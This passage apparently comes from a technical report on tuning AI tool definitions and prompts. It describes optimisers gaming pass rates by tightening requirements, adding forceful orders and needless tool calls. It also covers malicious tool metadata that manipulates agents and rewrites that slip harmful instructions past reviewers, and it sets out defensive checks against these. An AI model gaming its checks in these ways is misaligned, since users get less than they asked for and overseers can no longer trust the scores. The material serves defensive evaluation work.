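A further limitation, especially for overuse, is that the optimiser doesn't need to write an exploit down if the model already exploits the scoring without instructions. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model often left out the self-criticism before any optimisation. Agents also make needless tool calls even when descriptions are plain, so an optimiser may increase these calls without an explicit order, for instance by lengthening the list of situations in which the tool is useful.

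### Longer prompts and tightened requirements

Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, looked for gaming in prompts that ordinary optimisers had produced, and did not plant a flaw. They developed PrefPO at Distyl AI as an optimiser in which one model compares the outputs of two prompts against written criteria, and another rewrites the prompt that lost. The researchers compared it with TextGrad, which repeatedly revises a prompt using a model's written criticism.

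The researchers chose 148 prompts that GPT-4o had each failed at least once in 20 runs. The prompts had requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences. The optimisers rewrote each prompt separately to make GPT-4o meet its requirements more reliably. Some rewrites changed the requirements. One asked for exactly 65 sentences instead of at least 50, and others banned words that the original allowed. These changes make the output more likely to pass the check, but they give the user something narrower than they asked for.

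| Version of the prompts | Average length, relative to original | Flagged as gaming | Passed all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 12.8% | 0% |
| TextGrad | 14.7 | 85.8% | 84.5% |
| PrefPO | 4.7 | 37.2% | 82.4% |
| PrefPO, told to make minimal changes | 2.2 | 31% | 75.7% |

A language model, GPT-4.1, flagged the gaming, and no person checked its verdicts. It also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, so the absolute rates are probably too high. If those flags were all mistakes, and GPT-4.1 made mistakes equally often on the rewritten prompts but missed no real gaming, the true rates would still be far apart, at about 84% for TextGrad and 28% for PrefPO. TextGrad's additional gaming brought little benefit, because its 2.1-point lead in pass rate is well within the test's uncertainty.

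These figures apply only partly to tool definitions. Each of the 148 prompts had to satisfy one request, so an optimiser could fit it very closely to the check, whereas a tool definition must work for many tasks. Tool definitions also seem to grow much less in length. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, two methods of rewriting tool documentation lengthened it by only about a quarter.

Optimising a tool definition for task success can probably make its stated requirements stricter than the tool's real ones. Suppose a search tool can return up to 100 results, but the agent passes more test tasks when it asks for 10, because longer lists distract it. An optimiser could write "The limit must be 10" into the definition. The pass rate would rise, but a user who needed 60 results would no longer get them in one call. The sentence looks factual, so a reader would have to compare it with the schema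 or the code to find the mistake.

### What the extra pressure costs

A directive may help the tool that contains it but make the whole set of tools work worse. If the definitions of the calendar, company directory and document search tools each include "Always call this first", the agent can obey at most one. It may call all three on every request, or choose which to call first based on something irrelevant, such as their order in the list.

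The experiment by Faghih and colleagues shows that such claims can cancel out. Across ten models, a description with the sentence of praise and urging beat a plain one by 81.8% to 7.3%. Against a rival that had the same sentence and the other additions, it lost narrowly, by 36.8% to 38.3%. If every publisher adds such text, the tools may keep roughly the shares they started with, while every request carries more tokens and the descriptions give the agent less help in choosing.

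Tool definitions can also add instructions to an agent's prompt that nobody approved. A company may review its system prompt carefully but accept a new tool definition because the pass rate went up. Suppose the grader compares answers with a short reference text and rejects long ones. The optimiser adds "Keep every answer to one sentence" to the calendar tool's description, and more tasks pass. The model reads that description on every request, so it may also shorten an unrelated legal summary. An engineer who investigates will probably check the system prompt first, since few people expect a calendar tool to affect legal summaries.

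The text of a public MCP server's tool definitions is approved by the publisher, but usually not by the people whose agents read it. Under Anthropic's directory policy, descriptions should not create confusion or conflict with other listed servers. A publisher can't fully check for these problems because they depend on which other servers each user has connected.

The last cost concerns security. Attackers can deliberately write tool metadata that manipulates an agent, and corrupted feedback can carry unwanted instructions into optimised text. Forceful language is one sign that a reviewer might look for, but it helps only while honest tools rarely use it. Suppose a directory has 1,000 tools, of which 5 are malicious, and a filter flags every description that gives the model orders, including all 5 of those:

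| Honest tools that give orders | Honest tools flagged | Share of flagged tools that are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 20% |
| 10% | 100 | 5% |
| 40% | 398 | 1.2% |

If the share of honest descriptions that contain orders rises from 2% to 40%, a reviewer has to read 403 flagged descriptions instead of 25 to find the same 5 malicious ones. Nearly all of the 403 come from honest developers whose optimisers added orders because they raised the pass rate. Each of those developers may have gained a few points on a test suite, but together they have made the filter almost useless.

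## Checks that catch or limit these failures

A filter for forceful wording stops being useful once optimisers add commands to accurate definitions. Other checks also miss some failures, so a developer needs to know which failures each one can detect. The table groups common checks by which of the three gaps between pass rate and usefulness they address. The last three checks examine or limit the text itself, so they apply to all three gaps.

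| Gap | Check | Failure caught | Failure missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Fresh held-out tasks | Memorised tasks, lucky winners | Faults that all the tasks share |
| Sampling | Repeated runs | Luck in a single run | An unrepresentative set of tasks |
| Sampling | Limited feedback from held-out tasks | Gradual overfitting through reuse | Faults that all the tasks share |
| Setting | Other models and tool lists | Text fitted to one combination | Combinations nobody tried |
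| Setting | Later tasks | Memorised facts that have changed | Changes still to come |
| Grading | Tasks that need no call | Overuse | Needless calls on other tasks |
| Grading | Limits on calls and tokens | Long, wasteful runs | One needless call per request |
| Grading | Comparison of text with code | Invented facts and limits | Orders, which are neither true nor false |
| Grading | Rules in the schema | Invalid arguments | Valid but wrong arguments |
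| All | Limits on optimisation | Accumulated special cases | One short, harmful sentence |
| All | Deletion tests | Sentences that do nothing | Harmful sentences that raise the score |
| All | Human review | Obvious exploits | Harmful text that sounds sensible |

### Fresh tasks and repeated runs

The most direct remedy for a sampling gap is to test the final definition once, on tasks nobody has used before. In the invented ten-round log, the calendar team reported 76% when the true rate was 66%. A single run on 50 new tasks would have shown about 66%, with a standard error of 7 points. The team should also test the original definition on the new tasks, because those tasks may be easier or harder than the old ones.

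Running each task several times helps less than you might expect. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the agent passes task *i*. With *n* tasks and *m* runs of each, the variance of the average score is

(*V*ₜₐₛₖₛ + *V*ᵣᵤₙₛ / *m*) / *n*,

where *V*ₜₐₛₖₛ is the variance of *p*ᵢ across tasks and *V*ᵣᵤₙₛ the average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ). Suppose the agent always passes half of the tasks and passes the others 40% of the time. With 50 tasks run once each, the standard error is 6.5 points. Ten runs of each task reduce it to 4.5 points, and no number of repeats gets it below 4.2. Running 100 tasks once gives 4.6, so 50 extra tasks achieve nearly as much as 450 extra runs. Repeats are worth more when a developer compares two definitions on the same tasks, because differences in difficulty then largely cancel.

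*The Optimizer Is the Agent* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that had full control of the search for better system prompts, including which prompts to test and when to retest them. On a set of questions that require several facts, the model retested its best prompt without being told to at that point, and the prompt scored 4.2 points lower. Some drop was to be expected, since the prompt had been picked for its high first score. The model then noted that only consistent gains of 3 to 5 points would count as real.

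### Two ways to reuse held-out tasks

Realistic tasks take a lot of work to write, so developers want to reuse them. Two methods from 2015 make reuse safer by limiting the information each measurement provides. Both were designed for machine learning in general rather than for tool definitions.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, put a program between the analyst and the held-out data. Applied to tool definitions, their *reusable holdout* would work like this:

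1. The developer submits a definition, and the program computes its pass rates on the training tasks and the held-out tasks.
2. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds random noise, it returns the training score. The developer learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
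4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The noise limits how much any single held-out task can affect the answers, so a developer who acts on those answers can't fit a definition closely to particular tasks. The number of definitions that the program can check grows exponentially with the number of held-out tasks, as long as few of the definitions overfit. That condition is hard to meet here because an optimiser that reads the training failures will often produce definitions that score much higher on the training tasks than on the held-out ones. Each such definition uses up some of the budget.

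The *Ladder* is simpler. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed it for competitions in which teams submit predictions again and again and watch their scores on a public leaderboard. The Ladder reports a new score only if it beats the best reported score by more than a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. It also rounds each new score to a multiple of the margin. Here it is with a margin of 10 points, applied to the five versions that the calendar team kept:

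| Submission | Score on 50 held-out tasks | Score to beat | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Original text | 60% | none | 60% |
| 2. States the date format | 66% | 70% | 60% |
| 3. New sentence order | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| 4. Mentions all-day events | 72% | 70% | 70% |
| 5. Replaces several verbs | 76% | 80% | 70% |

The final reported score is 70%, much closer to the true 66% than the 76% the team announced. But the Ladder also hid the only real improvement when it happened, because the date format added 6 points and the margin was 10. A narrower margin would have revealed that improvement, but it would also have let through more gains due to luck.

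Blum and Hardt also give a version that calculates the margin from the results. The margin is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences between the new submission and the best one so far, divided by the square root of the number of tasks. If two definitions get different results on 9 of 50 tasks, the margin is about 6 points. This amounts to a significance test at roughly the 15% level, which is lenient. Blum and Hardt call their use of the test heuristic because later submissions depend on earlier scores.

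They tested this version with a simulated attack. The attacker submitted many sets of random yes-or-no answers, kept those that scored above 50%, and combined them by majority vote. The combined set's score kept rising on the 4,000 answers used by an ordinary leaderboard, but it did no better than chance on 8,000 others. The Ladder's scores stayed within the range expected from luck. An optimiser that keeps slightly higher-scoring wordings and merges them does something similar, even if nobody intends to cheat. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. Little overfitting had occurred there, so this result shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest, but it doesn't show that the contest needed it.

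Neither method offers a useful guarantee with a typical task suite. To keep the error below 10 points over ten submissions with 95% confidence, the published bound for the Ladder requires about 26,000 held-out tasks. The bound for the reusable holdout requires about a million, even with a budget of one. Both methods probably do better in practice than these worst-case figures, but with 50 tasks they are only good habits. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of data the Ladder needs also grows in proportion to the number of accounts submitting. Five teams that tune different tools on the same held-out tasks would be in much the same position as five accounts.

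A simpler version of the idea is to give the optimiser only the overall validation score. On competition mathematics, the prompts from Li and colleagues scored 52% on the test when the optimiser had only this score, and about 50% when it could read individual validation runs. Li and colleagues call this clear overfitting, but the two-point difference is about three attempts out of the 150 in one test. The result agrees with the theory and doesn't conflict with the research-agent study. In that study, an overall score helped the optimiser less than detailed comments did, but the comments concerned training tasks. Optimisers need detailed feedback on training tasks and as little information as possible about the other tasks.

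### Other models, other tools, later tasks

None of these methods helps with a setting gap, which shows up only when a developer changes the conditions. A reasonable set of tests would cover two or three models, each tested with the usual tools, with several similar tools added, and without any tool that the definition mentions by name. Anthropic found that even whether a service's name came at the start or the end of its tools' names affected its evaluations, and the effect varied by model.

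Testing more combinations also produces more false alarms. If each of 12 independent comparisons has a 5% chance of showing a loss that isn't real, there is a 46% chance that at least one will. A developer should repeat the comparison on new tasks before rejecting a definition because of a surprising loss.

The optimiser can't have memorised tasks that arrive after it has finished. These later tasks contain new names, dates and project codes, so a definition with a stale answer in it will start to fail. But they arrive only after release, so a company can limit the damage by giving the new definition to a small share of users first and keeping the old text ready to restore.

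Developers should rerun the whole suite when they change models. Anthropic recommends this for skills and suggests a second run with the skill switched off. If the new model passes without it, a skill that taught the older model some technique may no longer be necessary. A skill that records how a particular team reviews contracts is still needed, because a better model can't guess the team's procedure. A developer would learn little about a tool's wording by switching the tool off, so the equivalent test is to replace its definition with a plain one that states the same facts. If the new model does as well with the plain definition, the tuned phrases are no longer needed.

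### Tasks where the agent should not call

To catch overuse, the test suite needs requests that should not trigger the tool, and the grader has to count any call on them as an error. Some should be near misses, such as a request to translate "See you on Friday" when the tool is a calendar, because these reveal a loose description fastest. Others should be ordinary requests unrelated to the tool, in roughly the proportion that users send them.

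A small number of such tasks gives weak assurance. If an agent makes no needless calls in *k* independent tasks, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*k*, which is 6% for 50 tasks. In the earlier skill example, a rate of 0.3% was enough to cancel the benefit of pushier wording, and ruling that out would take about 1,000 tasks with no needless calls. Each test takes little compute, though, because the developer can stop it as soon as the agent has decided whether to call the tool.

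Limits on calls and tokens catch longer runs like those that Hasan and colleagues saw with fuller descriptions. A developer can set the call limit near the number that the agent's longer successful runs took with the old definition. A hard limit will stop an agent that is repeating itself, but also one that is close to solving a difficult task. Subtracting a small amount from the score for each call is less strict, but the developer has to decide how much to subtract. Neither approach distinguishes needless calls from useful ones, so the developer still has to check which calls the agent stopped making. When Netflix's optimiser reduced the number of calls, answer quality fell on two of three servers.

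### Comparing the text with the tool

The pass rate gives no direct information on whether a description is true. A developer, or a model with access to the code, can go through the text sentence by sentence and try to prove each claim wrong:

| Sentence | Test |
|---|---|
| "Times are in the user's own time zone." | Create an event from another time zone and read it back |
| "Returns at most 50 rows." | Run a search with 60 matches |
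| "The limit must be 10." | Ask for 11 results |
| "Always check the calendar before answering." | No test of the code can confirm this |

The third test would expose a tightened requirement, which an optimiser might write because shorter lists suit the agent. The same procedure would catch limits invented by a rewriting model that never calls the tool. It would not catch omissions, because every remaining sentence can still be true after the optimiser deletes, for example, the warning that recent events may be missing. The developer should therefore also check whether each fact in the old text is still in the new one.

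Comparing a tool's description with its schema is sometimes enough to find a fault, as in an example from Hasan and colleagues. The description, from a Yahoo Finance server, says to use either the `period` parameter or "start and end", but names no parameters for start and end. In their scenario, a model asked about last March therefore requests several years of prices. An altered copy of the server has `start_date` and `end_date`, both with a stated format, and the model requests the right month. The paper offers this as an illustration, without measurements.

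The altered server also shows how to move a rule out of a tool's description. If a tool accepts at most 100 results, the schema can set a maximum of 100, and the server can reject a request for 101 with a message giving the allowed range. Anthropic recommends strict input definitions and error messages that explain how to correct the call. A rule enforced by the server holds for every model, whatever the description's wording, which removes one reason for the optimiser to write "You MUST". But validation can't check whether a call serves the user's purpose, so it would accept a calendar search in the middle of a translation.

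### Limiting the optimiser

Another approach is to constrain the optimiser so that fewer faults arise. Fu and colleagues designed TextReg to counter "prompt distributional overfitting" by keeping prompts short and general. They tested it mainly on prompts for single-turn reasoning, not on tool definitions. A model first sorts the feedback from failed examples. In a counting task, it would keep a general rule, such as listing every item before counting, and discard a patch, such as treating tomatoes as vegetables. After each rewrite, TextReg measures whether the prompt has grown by more than 20%, and a model judges whether its rules have become narrower. If so, TextReg adds an instruction to shorten or generalise the prompt in the next rewrite.

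The researchers tuned prompts on two kinds of logic puzzle with three objects, then tested them on puzzles with five and seven objects, using four models that had played no part in the tuning. They compared TextReg with TextGrad, the optimiser from the PrefPO study. These averages come from the paper's results:

| Prompts | New three-object puzzles, tuning model | Five and seven objects, other models |
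|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt to reason step by step | not reported | 53.3% |
| TextGrad | 91.0% | 53.2% |
| TextGrad with a penalty on length | not reported | 55.5% |
| TextGrad with as many optimiser calls as TextReg | not reported | 57.9% |
| TextReg | 88.8% | 60.2% |

On the shifted puzzles, ordinary optimisation did no better on average than a fixed prompt. TextReg gained 7 points, but it also made twice as many calls to the rewriting model. With the same number of calls, TextGrad closed two thirds of the gap, which leaves about 2 points that the extra calls don't explain.

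TextGrad was about 2 points ahead on three-object puzzles. A developer who chose between the two using held-out tasks from the original source would have picked the prompts that did worse elsewhere. This kind of restraint can look worse unless the developer also tests under changed conditions.

Prompt length alone is a poor guide to accuracy. Over 12 steps, TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 to 351 tokens, and accuracy on seven-object puzzles fell from 42.0% to 39.8%. But another optimiser, REVOLVE, ended with shorter prompts than TextReg (131 tokens against 160) and lower accuracy (43.9% against 47.0%). A simple length penalty would be even riskier for tool definitions, because many originals are already too short and the penalty would favour leaving out needed details such as a date format.

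Optimisers may also detect and correct overfitting themselves. In one run by Li and colleagues, the model added advice on particular kinds of mathematics problem to a system prompt. Training accuracy rose from 60% to 66.7%, but the validation score was 50.2%, below the original prompt's 51.1%. The model wrote that "domain-specific additions hurt validation generalization even when they help train" and spent the rest of the run simplifying the prompt.

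This behaviour is encouraging, but the model acted on very little evidence. The validation set had 45 problems, each attempted five times, so the model based a permanent lesson on the difference between 113 and 115 correct answers out of 225. Its final prompt, which was new and unvalidated, scored 52.0% on the test, compared with 49.3% for the best validated prompt, a difference of four correct answers out of 150. The simplification may well have been right, but this run can't establish that. It is still useful to detect that a training gain has failed to carry over, which an optimiser given only training scores can't do.

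The crudest limit is to stop after one rewrite. This leaves little chance of picking a rewrite that scored well by luck, and it works well for text that routes requests, but the agent in the study by Lu and colleagues gained from later rounds. TextReg's puzzle prompts didn't gain from more steps, scoring 47.5% on seven objects after three steps and 47.0% after twelve. Even one rewrite can copy an answer from a failed run or add "Always check the calendar". A sensible compromise is to continue only while the failed runs show a new kind of misunderstanding about the tool, and to stop when the rewrites only rephrase the definition.

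### Deleting sentences and reading changes

A deletion test removes one sentence from the definition and reruns the suite. If nothing gets worse, the sentence may be unnecessary. Hasan and colleagues removed whole kinds of information and found that leaving out usage examples caused no statistically significant loss for any combination of model and domain.

A sentence may still help even if removing it causes no significant loss, because small effects are hard to detect. Suppose that removing a sentence changes the outcome on 10% of tasks and lowers the pass rate by 2 points. The standard error of the difference over *n* tasks is about √(0.1/*n*), so the loss reaches twice its standard error only at about 1,000 tasks. Testing every sentence in a ten-sentence description would then take about 11,000 runs, including 1,000 with the full text. Deletion tests are therefore practical for finding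 the one sentence behind a large change, but not for deciding whether to keep each line.

Sentences also overlap. If two of them state the date format, deleting either has no effect but deleting both does harm, so the developer should remove sentences one at a time, testing each removal on the already shortened text, instead of testing each against the full text and then cutting them all at once. Testing changes separately also helps when adding text. In a run on Terminal-Bench, the optimiser of Li and colleagues made three additions at once, and the validation score dropped by 3 points. The optimiser then returned to the earlier prompt, which had scored 63.6%, and added a single sentence about formatting. The new prompt scored 71.2%.

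The greatest danger is deleting text based on the pass rate alone, which would remove the warning about recent calendar events and keep the instruction to check the calendar. A verified fact should stay unless someone has a reason to think users don't need it. For an instruction or praise, the developer can check how deleting it affects needless calls as well as the pass rate, much as Biddulph and Carroll removed exploits from prompts and then measured what they really wanted.

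Human review is most useful when the reviewer sees each change beside the failed runs that prompted it and a note of which requests the test suite leaves out. Reviewers can also compare the outputs of two versions with the labels hidden, as a model does in Anthropic's skill-creator. Human review won't scale to hundreds of rewrites, so it makes sense to reserve it for definitions the developer is about to release.

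### When a check becomes part of the score

A developer who finds a good check will be tempted to add it to the optimiser's score. It then becomes part of the proxy, and the optimiser may find a way to satisfy it that doesn't help anyone:

| Check added to the score | What could satisfy it without helping users |
|---|---|
| Held-out or later tasks | Details copied from those tasks |
| Repeated runs | Text that fits the same tasks more reliably |
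| Limited feedback | A lucky version that clears the margin |
| Other models and tool lists | Wording fitted to the ones on the test |
| Tasks that need no call | A list of exceptions that matches the suite |
| Limits on calls and tokens | Guessing instead of looking something up |
| Agreement with the code | Only trivial claims, with useful guidance removed |
| Few invalid calls | A schema narrower than the tool |
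| Limits on growth | Missing facts and warnings |
| Little loss when any sentence is deleted | The same order stated twice |
| Human approval | Harmful instructions in mild language |

Some checks can still count towards the score. Unless the optimiser loses points for needless calls, it has no feedback that would lead it away from wording such as "Always". Adding tasks that penalise needless calls improves the proxy, though it remains a proxy. The developer can put some of these tasks in the optimiser's suite and keep others, written by someone else about different subjects, for the final measurement. Checks that compare the definition with the tool's code are harder to exploit, provided that the optimiser can't also edit the code, because the code determines whether the tool returns 60 rows.

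Keeping a check out of the score doesn't fully protect it either. Suppose a reviewer misses a harmful instruction one time in ten, and the team asks the optimiser for another version after each rejection. If every version contains such an instruction and the reviewer's errors are independent, the chance that one gets through within 20 attempts is 88%. The team is selecting for the reviewer's approval, even though the optimiser never receives the verdict as a score. After a rejection, the team should therefore find out why the optimiser keeps writing the instruction, and change the tasks or the grader before asking for another version.
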